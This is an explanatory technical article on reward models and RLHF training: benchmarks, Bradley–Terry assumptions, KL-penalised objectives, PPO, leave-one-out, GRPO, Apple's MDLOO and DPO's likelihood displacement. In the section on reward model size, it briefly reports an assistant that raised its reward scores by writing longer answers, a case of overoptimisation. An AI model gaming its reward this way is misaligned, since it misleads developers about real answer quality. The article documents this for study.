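In 2025 Apple also trained a second reward model solely to select prompts, because its graders often disagreed. According to the 2025 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, extra heads on this model estimated how well the preference labels for a prompt would match the model's own predictions of how helpful each answer was. Apple kept the prompts with the best match from each group of similar prompts. Training on these prompts raised graders' overall satisfaction by 1.3% to 2.0%, depending on the locale, compared with the previous set.

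### Why it can be larger than the assistant

The reward model is used during training, before the assistant ships. In Apple's 2025 system, one group of machines generates answers and gets their scores from a reward model on a remote server, while another group updates the assistant's weights. The phone receives only the finished assistant, so the reward model doesn't have to fit in the phone's memory.

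Apple's two reports don't give the size of its reward model. NVIDIA used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to train assistants with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, the reward model takes up 144 GB. It runs faster than its size suggests because it processes each finished answer in one pass instead of generating text token by token.

NVIDIA also tested whether the extra size helps. It trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same preference data, then used reward models across that range to train the same 7-billion-parameter assistant. The largest produced the assistant with the best style-corrected score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. It also raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by about 3% compared with the smallest, but results for code barely differed. The assistant trained with the 7-billion-parameter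 reward model scored much lower after NVIDIA corrected for style, because it had raised its scores partly by writing longer answers, a case of overoptimisation.

Large reward models can learn shortcuts too. If the better answer in most pairs comes from the stronger language model, a reward model may learn to recognise that model's style. NVIDIA countered this by reversing the pattern in some of its data. It altered prompts to be slightly off-topic, had the stronger model answer them, and paired these polished answers that missed the original prompt with good answers from a weaker model.

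### Testing a reward model

The first widely used test was *RewardBench* (2024). Each item has a prompt, a good answer and a bad one, and the reward model passes if it scores the good answer higher, so guessing passes half the items. By 2025 the best models passed more than 95%, and the benchmark had become a poor guide to their usefulness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

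*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. A model that judged each pair correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pick the right answer 73% of the time (0.9³). About 70% of the prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and that earlier tests had not used.

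The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Ties are questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Otherwise, the assistant could learn to prefer "red" to "green" more strongly than it learns to avoid "brown".

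The top model in their table, an 8-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues' series, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. This weakness matters when training assistants that must meet exact conditions, many of which a program can check more reliably.

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness depends on how the model is used. Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter assistant write 16 answers to each test prompt, and had 113 reward models each choose the best. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train assistants by reinforcement learning. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark produced assistants of similar quality.

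A mismatch between the reward model and the assistant hurt the results more. Some of the highest-scoring reward models started from a different instruction-tuned model than the assistant did, and the assistants trained with them were much worse. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. That advice suits companies such as Apple, which already train their own models.

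Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write a critique of the answers before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.37 between their accuracy on one benchmark and the quality of the trained assistant. The correlation was 0.95 for a measure that also checked the reasons behind each verdict. The accuracy scores all fell between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. Even so, checking the reasons distinguished these models when accuracy alone could not.

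### How small a reward model can be

Liu and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters using the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Averaged over seven benchmarks, their 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 75.2%, ahead of the 73.8% of the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion. The results on RewardBench 2 are less even:

| Reward model | Average (%) | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Ties |
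|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 0.6 billion | 61.3 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 71.6 | 34.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, 1.7 billion | 68.3 | 65.8 | 45.0 | 72.7 | 48.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, 4 billion | 75.5 | 77.3 | 46.2 | 73.2 | 67.4 |
| Earlier open model, 70 billion | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 86.2 |

The small models do well in mathematics but much worse on ties, where the smallest gives very different scores to equally good answers. The two smallest are also weak on facts.

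These results are consistent with NVIDIA's. NVIDIA found that larger models did better when the data stayed the same, and larger models also did better within Liu and colleagues' series. Liu and colleagues' small models could beat much larger ones because of their training data, 26 million pairs selected from 40 million. Language models supplied most of the new labels, but in one test, filtering by people raised the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1.

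*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) tests reward models with only 150 and 400 million parameters. These networks fill in a blank and can use the text on both sides of it. The prompt contains both answers and ends with "The better option is choice", followed by the blank. Three 400-million-parameter models, one each for chat, reasoning and safety, averaged 86.4% on the original RewardBench, against 91.0% for a 70-billion-parameter model. The small reasoning model scored about the same as the large model on reasoning (91.2% against 90.6%), but the small chat model scored lower on chat (78.8% against 89.7%). A single small model trained for all three areas averaged only 75.6%.

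Pan notes that the results aren't directly comparable, because the official test has the reward model score each answer alone. In reinforcement learning, scoring eight answers to a prompt takes eight runs of an ordinary reward model, whereas comparing every pair would take 28 runs of Pan's.

Generative reward models of modest size are also improving. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained one with 7 billion parameters on 74,000 pairs. It scored 79.2% on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 and 70.2% on safety. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3, which gives an ordinary numerical score and was trained on far more data, had scored 77.0% and 94.0%. The critiques also require a lot of computation. Su and colleagues' model averaged about 4,400 tokens per judgement, which would add up quickly across 820,000 answers.

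### What a single score assumes

The Bradley–Terry model gives an answer the same reward whoever is judging. Suppose half the raters like short summaries and choose A over a longer B 90% of the time, while the other half do the opposite. Overall, A wins half the comparisons, so training gives A and B the same reward, although almost everyone has a strong preference. Raters who didn't care about length would produce the same data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identifying such hidden groups requires rankings of three or more answers, not just comparisons of two. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual preferences, and reports that its scores predict the quality of trained assistants much better than other benchmarks' scores.

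Rewards also have to be transitive. If A has a higher reward than B, and B than C, then A has a higher reward than C. But people's choices can be circular. A rater might prefer a 20-word summary to a 10-word one, and a 30-word one to the 20-word one, because the longer summary is more complete, but prefer the 10-word summary to the 30-word one because 30 words is too long. No three rewards can reproduce these choices. If all three preferences are equally strong, the best fit is three equal rewards.

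Even when raters' preferences aren't circular, the Bradley-Terry model determines how they combine. If raters choose A over B 69% of the time and B over C 69% of the time, the model implies that they choose A over C 83% of the time. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes methods that estimate the preference between two answers directly, without this rule, but these methods don't produce the single score that ordinary reinforcement learning uses.

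The model's third assumption is that an answer's reward doesn't depend on the alternatives. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces this to a choice rule from psychology, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its strength. Suppose a short and a long summary are equally popular, and a developer adds a near-copy of the short one. Under the rule, each would get a third of the choices, raising the combined share of the short versions from a half to two thirds. More plausibly, the people who like short summaries would split between the two short versions, and the long one would keep its half.

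*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) used the same rule to turn reward models' scores for the four answers in RewardBench 2 into probabilities, then compared those probabilities with how often the models were right. The best-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. A developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers can ignore poor calibration, because only the order of the scores matters. Reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between scores, so a reward model that ranks answers correctly can still push the assistant too hard towards some of them.

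## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

Developers combine the reward with a penalty on KL divergence from the reference model, so that large score gaps don't move the assistant too far from that model.

### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt $x$, developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

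The first term is the average reward of answers sampled from the policy. The constant $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of drift from the reference model. Without this penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward model had scored it wrongly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near answers that the reward model scores accurately and preserves variety in the policy's answers.

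The best policy has an exact formula. Writing out the divergence and collecting everything in one sum gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, fixes that:

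$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no effect on $Z(x)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference model summarises the email about Tuesday's meeting vaguely with probability 0.8 and precisely with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores the vague summary 0 and the precise one 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the vague summary's weight stays at 0.8 and the precise one's becomes $0.2 \times e^{2}$, or about 1.48. Dividing by the total of 2.28 gives the precise summary a probability of 0.65. With $\beta = 0.1$, the precise summary's weight is $0.2 \times e^{10}$, about 4,400, and its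 probability is almost 1.

At $\beta = 0.5$, this policy gets an average reward of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.24 for drifting 0.47 nats, for a net score of 0.41. The untrained policy scores 0.20. A policy that always gave the precise summary would get a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.80, so it would score no better than the untrained one.

Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. A gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Preference pairs leave an arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores, but it has no effect on the optimum because only the gap matters. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any constant that depends only on the prompt. The scale of the scores matters because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving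 $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ that suits one reward model may be far too low for another.

The formula also shows why the reference model matters so much. At $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model needs a reward 6.9 points higher to become equally likely. RLHF therefore mostly selects among answers the instruction-tuned model might already have written.

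Developers can't apply the formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula so that $Z(x)$ cancels out. Reinforcement learning instead uses sampled answers to move the model towards the optimum in small steps.

### The policy gradient

It helps to fold the penalty into the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

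If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the logarithm for an answer is 5 nats, a score of 2.0 becomes 1.5. The objective $J$ is the average of $R$ over answers from the policy.

To improve $J$, the training program needs its gradient, which is the direction in which to change the model's weights $\theta$. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

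Because $R$ contains $\pi$, the gradient has another term, $-\beta$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi$. This average is zero because the probabilities always add up to one.

The right-hand side is an average, so a program can estimate it by sampling. It draws answers from the policy, finds the weight change that would make each one more likely, and multiplies that change by the answer's reward. Before the multiplication, and apart from scaling by length, this is the same change that instruction tuning would make if the answer were an example to imitate. So the policy gradient amounts to instruction tuning on the model's own answers, scaled by their rewards, and a negative reward makes an answer less likely.

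Estimates from a few samples can be very noisy. Suppose the reward model scores the vague summary from the earlier example 100 and the precise one 101, instead of 0 and 1, and there is no penalty. When the policy writes the precise summary, the update raises that summary's raw score by 101 × 0.8, or 80.8. When it writes the vague one, as it does four times in five, the update lowers the precise summary's raw score by 100 × 0.2, or 20. The average change is 0.2 × 80.8 − 0.8 × 20 = 0.16, which is correct, but estimating it accurately would take a huge number of samples.

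Subtracting a baseline from the rewards removes most of this noise. If the baseline is the average reward of 100.2, the two pushes become +0.64 and +0.04. Both now go in the right direction, and their average is still 0.16. The baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on the sampled answer. The reward minus the baseline is an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the answer is than the policy's typical answer to the same prompt. The main algorithms differ largely in how they estimate the advantage and keep each update small.

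### PPO's critic and clipping

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, became the standard algorithm for early RLHF, including the training of InstructGPT. It treats each token as a separate action and gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. If the critic predicts 0.3 after "The meeting moves from Tuesday to" and 0.9 after "Thursday", PPO can credit "Thursday" with an advantage of 0.6, even though the reward model scores only the finished summary.

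A wrong prediction gives a wrong advantage, so PPO has a setting, $\lambda$, for how much to rely on the critic. At 0, each token's advantage comes from the change in the critic's prediction, as in the example. At 1, the advantage is the reward the answer received minus the critic's prediction at that point. Low values reduce noise but let the critic's errors into training.

Generating text is slow, so PPO usually makes several updates with each batch of answers. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly out-of-date policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio $f = \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and it clips the ratio to keep the policy from moving too far. For a token with advantage $A$, it maximises

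$$\min\big(f A,\ \mathrm{clip}(f,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.50. If its advantage is positive, the objective increases with the token's probability up to 0.60. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If its advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.40. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping doesn't apply when an update has moved the probability the wrong way. For example, if the token has a positive advantage but has dropped to 0.35, training can still raise its probability.

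PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. The critic typically starts as a copy of the reward model, as *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes. If all four have 3 billion parameters, their weights alone take 24 GB at 16 bits each. The policy and the critic need more memory because they are being trained. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes for each of their parameters, to hold the weights, gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which comes to 48 GB per model. With the two frozen models, the total is 108 GB. Removing the critic reduces it to 60 GB.

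Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that RLHF doesn't need PPO's critic or clipping. PPO's designers had in mind policies that start from random weights, where gradients are noisy and one bad update can ruin the policy. A language model that has already been instruction-tuned gives most of its probability to a few plausible tokens at each step, so its updates are much steadier.

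Their experiments support this. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, reward improved as they raised $\lambda$ and was highest at 1, the setting that relies least on the critic. Turning off clipping made no meaningful difference, since clipping had been active less than 5% of the time on average. Across their models and datasets, the most basic form of policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate.

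### Leave-one-out and GRPO

If the policy writes several answers to each prompt, the other answers can provide the baseline. The leave-one-out method gives each of $K$ answers the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = R(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(x, y_j)$$

Suppose four summaries of the email score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Each summary's advantage is its score minus the average of the other three. The best summary has an advantage of 1.33, because the others average 0.67. The summary that scored 1.0 has an advantage of zero, because the others also average 1.0. The two that scored 0.5 each have an advantage of −0.67. Training makes the best summary more likely and the two worst less likely, and it has no direct effect on the one that scored 1.0.

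Each answer's baseline excludes that answer's reward because a baseline must not depend on the sampled answer. Averaging all four rewards would have shrunk every advantage by a quarter. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that excluding the answer's reward makes the estimate unbiased, and that the method saves the memory a critic would use. It requires more sampling, although a developer can use every sample for training as well as for the baselines. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the method outperformed PPO, DPO and training on only the best of the sampled answers, on all their datasets and models.

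Without a critic, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a summary says "The meeting moves from Tuesday to Friday" and one day is wrong, a low score makes "The meeting moves from" less likely along with the wrong day. Samples with the same opening and the right day make the opening more likely again, so the errors tend to cancel over many samples.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also compares answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the average of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

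| Reward | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.63 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |

The division makes the size of the update independent of the reward model's scale, but it also magnifies small differences. If the four summaries had scored 1.02, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99, GRPO would give them the same advantages as in the table, while leave-one-out would give the best one an advantage of only 0.03. Gaps that small may well be noise in the reward model. In its original form, GRPO also keeps PPO's clipped ratio for each token and puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

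*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses LOOP, a method for training multi-turn agents that combines leave-one-out advantages with PPO's clipped objective. The clipping lets developers reuse a batch for several updates. With only one update per batch, the old and new policies are the same when the program computes the gradient, so every probability ratio between them is 1 and LOOP becomes plain leave-one-out.

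A tutorial from the company Thinking Machines, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* like the textbook, replaces separate scores with a tournament. A preference model compares every pair of answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. If the preference model agreed with the scores above and a tie counted as half a win, the four summaries would get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The second-best summary would then have a positive leave-one-out advantage of 0.22, because the margin of each win doesn't affect the rewards.

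### Apple's 2024 algorithm

Apple combined leave-one-out advantages with a different way of limiting each update. The 2024 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* names the result MDLOO, for "mirror descent with leave-one-out estimation". It treats a whole answer as one action and has no critic. In iteration $k$, the current policy $\pi_k$ writes $K$ answers to each prompt in a batch. The program scores them with $R$, which already includes the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and computes their leave-one-out advantages. It then adjusts the weights to increase

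$$\Psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)}\,\hat{A}_k(x,y)\Big] - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

averaged over prompts. (Apple prints the objective without the ratio, but the gradient it derives contains it. Without the ratio, the first term wouldn't depend on the new weights at all.)

The algorithm therefore has two KL penalties. The one inside $R$, with weight $\beta$, measures the total drift from the instruction-tuned model. The one with weight $\gamma$ measures only the drift since the start of the current iteration, so it resets to zero when the next iteration begins. This second penalty serves the same purpose as PPO's clipping, but it grows smoothly with the drift instead of setting a fixed limit on each token.

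The two-summary example shows how the penalties work together. Each iteration has the same mathematical form as the original objective, with $\pi_k$ in place of the reference model and $\gamma$ in place of $\beta$. Solving it exactly would therefore multiply the odds of the precise summary by $e^{\Delta R/\gamma}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the gap between the rewards is 1 in the first iteration, and the precise summary's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40. It is now more likely than under the reference model, so the penalty lowers its $R$ to 0.65, while the vague summary's rises to 0.15. The gap has halved, so the next iteration raises the probability only to 0.53. The following two iterations raise it to 0.59 and 0.62, and it eventually settles at 0.65, the optimum for $\beta = 0.5$. A larger $\gamma$ would slow the convergence but wouldn't change the final probability.

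Apple reports that training was more stable and gave better results with leave-one-out advantages than with the raw reward or the reward minus a running average. It also found MDLOO more effective than PPO. Apple gives no figures for these comparisons, but they agree with what Ahmadian and colleagues measured.

### Apple's 2025 training system

In 2025 Apple used leave-one-out as its main algorithm for both the on-device and the server model, and it rebuilt the training system around it. A simple system alternates between generating answers with the policy and updating its weights. All the machines have to wait for the longest answers in each batch, and the best hardware arrangement for generating text is not the best one for training.

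Apple avoids this wait by generating answers and updating the model at the same time, on separate groups of machines. According to the 2025 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, the generating machines put their answers and rewards in a store called a replay buffer. The updating machines train on answers from the buffer and periodically publish new weights, which the generating machines load. Some answers in the buffer therefore come from slightly older weights than the ones the updating machines are changing.

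The new system performed similarly to Apple's earlier alternating system while using 37.5% fewer devices and 75% less compute time. It therefore needs about 16% as many device-hours (0.625 × 0.25) if "compute time" means the length of the run, or 25% if it already counts every device.

The design also makes it easier to use different rewards for different prompts. The reward model provided the rewards for general text prompts in all languages and for most prompts with images. For mathematics, and for science and engineering problems that involve an image, a program compared the answer with the known one. This is called a verifiable reward, and it has no learned bias toward confident or long-winded answers. Apple combined RLHF and training on verifiable rewards in one stage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes them as separate stages, with preferences mainly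 shaping style and verifiable rewards raising ability in areas where a program can check the answer.

Leave-one-out makes the combination workable because it compares rewards only within the same prompt. If one of four solutions to a problem is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1, −0.33, −0.33 and −0.33. The scales still need some care, because a gap of 3 between two reward-model scores affects the update three times as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong solution.

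With verifiable rewards, if every solution to a problem is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This problem is worse for small models. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all four attempts in 81% of cases, and all 16 in 44%. A small model therefore needs easier problems or more attempts than a large one.

Apple reports significant gains from this stage, especially in human preferences. Apple's overview of its 2026 models doesn't name an algorithm.

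### What goes wrong in very small models

Many developers regard PPO as too unstable for models below about 500 million parameters. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) investigated why in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*. They trained five models from the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, with 70 to 410 million parameters, separately on simple children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia articles. Each of the 15 runs included instruction tuning, training a reward model and 250 steps of PPO. The researchers made the rejected text themselves, by cutting a passage off halfway, shuffling its sentences or swapping in the continuation of a different passage, rather than having people compare answers.

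One of the three kinds of failure the researchers found was a software fault. To save memory, they trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the rest of the model frozen. Some versions of the standard libraries froze the adapter too when PPO began. Training then ran normally and reported a loss, but the model didn't change. The researchers fixed this by merging the tuned adapter into the model and attaching a new one.

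The second failure came from rounding. PPO's importance ratio depends on the difference between two log-probabilities that are often nearly equal, and the 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits. If the log-probabilities of an answer are −100.2 and −100.3, bfloat16 rounds them to −100 and −100.5, and the ratio comes out as 1.65 instead of 1.11. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, Haque and colleagues saw ratios above a million within the first few steps, so they switched to 32-bit numbers for this stage.

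In the third failure, extreme rewards drove the policy to produce incoherent text. The fix was to standardise the rewards and cap them at three standard deviations, skip any small batch whose average ratio exceeded 5, and restore the previous weights whenever an update produced an invalid number.

A test on the smallest model only partly supports the diagnosis. Without any fixes, the model's reward didn't change, as expected if the adapter was frozen. When the researchers unfroze the adapter by hand, training crashed on the first small batch, but that version also had no reference model, so the crash can't be attributed to rounding alone. With all the fixes, training finished.

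A run could train stably without improving. The table shows how much PPO changed the average reward, with the model's perplexity after instruction tuning in brackets. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Each run had its own reward scale, so the sizes of the changes are only roughly comparable.

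| Model | Children's stories | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | −0.08 (51.4) | −0.19 (70.3) | −0.06 (115.1) |
| SmolLM2, 135 million | +0.23 (7.0) | −0.19 (18.8) | +0.02 (24.4) |
| Pythia, 160 million | +0.24 (13.5) | −0.20 (29.4) | +0.04 (53.5) |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | +0.72 (5.3) | 0.00 (12.7) | +0.27 (16.7) |
| Pythia, 410 million | +1.36 (6.5) | −0.26 (16.2) | −1.04 (25.4) |

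Only four of these changes are statistically significant: the gains of the two largest models on stories, the gain of the 360-million model on Wikipedia, and the loss of the 410-million model on Wikipedia. Haque and colleagues conclude that PPO needs a fluent starting model, with a perplexity below about 20, and a reward model that can tell good text from bad, and that both matter more than the number of parameters. A model that writes poorly produces text unlike anything the reward model has learned to score, so the reward model's scores are close to noise.

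Fluency looks necessary, since no run above 20 gained more than 0.04, but it isn't sufficient, because three of the eight runs below 20 gained nothing. All three were on news, where none of the five models improved. The kind of text may therefore matter as much as fluency, perhaps because shuffled and truncated passages are a poor guide to what makes a news article good.

The gains are also weaker evidence than they appear. The 59.9% win rate for the largest gain was calculated from the reward model's scores, which PPO had trained the policy to raise. No one checked whether readers preferred the text. The study also leaves open whether its threshold applies to leave-one-out, to GRPO or to models with a billion parameters, the size of the smallest on-device assistants.

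Han and Zhang also tested adapters and leave-one-out on their half-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and used a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model to judge the results. Training only an adapter gave a win rate of 0.575 after instruction tuning and 0.665 after DPO, both higher than with full training. Leave-one-out's win rate depended on which reward model scored responses during training. It was 0.695 with a reward model built on DeBERTa, a capable text-reading network, but 0.530 and 0.535 with two built on DistilBERT, a smaller network designed for speed. Both of the lower rates were well below DPO's.

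With 200 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, so leave-one-out's lead over DPO (0.695 to 0.665) could be chance. The 16-point gap between the reward models is too large to be chance. For a model this small, a better reward model mattered more than the choice between leave-one-out and DPO.

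## Learning from preferences without online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the assistant writes new answers throughout training, and a reward model scores each one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both steps by training the assistant on a fixed set of preference pairs, with a loss much like the one used to train a reward model. Rejection sampling still uses a reward model, but only to pick answers for ordinary instruction tuning.

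### Solving for the reward

The best policy under the KL-penalised objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for that policy. Rafailov and colleagues worked in the other direction and solved for the reward that would make a given policy the best one:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

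The normalising constant $Z(x)$ is still a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

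Each of the two terms acts as an implicit reward, so the policy serves as its own reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, apart from a constant for each prompt. That constant changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen summary by 2 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 1. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.1. The gap of 0.3 corresponds to a 57% predicted probability that the chosen summary is preferred, and the loss falls to 0.55.

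Each update raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. Its strength is $\beta$ times the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected answer is better than the chosen one (0.43 here). Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO keeps pushing the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers apart, though the push weakens as the gap grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a predicted preference of 95% requires a gap of 29 nats, and if raters always chose the same answer, the loss would keep falling beyond that. IPO, a variant of DPO, instead minimises the squared distance from a fixed gap of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 nats here. Apple's soft labels for reward models also set a target that training can overshoot.

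DPO needs only the policy and the reference model in memory. For a 3-billion-parameter model, under the same assumptions as for PPO, they take 54 GB instead of 108 GB. Leave-one-out needs only slightly more, 60 GB, so DPO's main advantage over it is that training never pauses for the model to generate text.

### When the good answer becomes less likely

Suppose instead that training lowers the chosen summary's log-probability by 3 nats and the rejected one's by 8. The implicit rewards are −0.3 and −0.8, so the gap is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. This loss is lower than the 0.55 in the first case, even though the chosen summary is now only a twentieth as likely as it was before training, because the loss depends only on the gap. Since probabilities add up to one, the probability lost by the two summaries must have moved to answers outside the pair.

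Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as the same summary in other words, but it can also be catastrophic. They used DPO to train small models on a single prompt, which asked for a one-word answer on whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the words that gained most. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

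Their explanation starts with how a language model scores each possible next token. The model computes a list of numbers for the text so far and multiplies it by a list that belongs to that token. DPO moves the text's list in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining difference can point in an unwanted direction.

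A toy version needs only one number per token, for how affirmative it is. Let "Never" have −2, "No" −1 and "Yes" +1. The direction of training is −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards "Yes". After a step of size 1, each token's score has changed by its own number:

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
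| Yes | +1 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES, from the embeddings the model computes at each token. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of these embeddings over the chosen and rejected answers, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

Researchers trained models on groups of 512 preference pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one. A developer would collect this kind of pair to teach an assistant to be brief.

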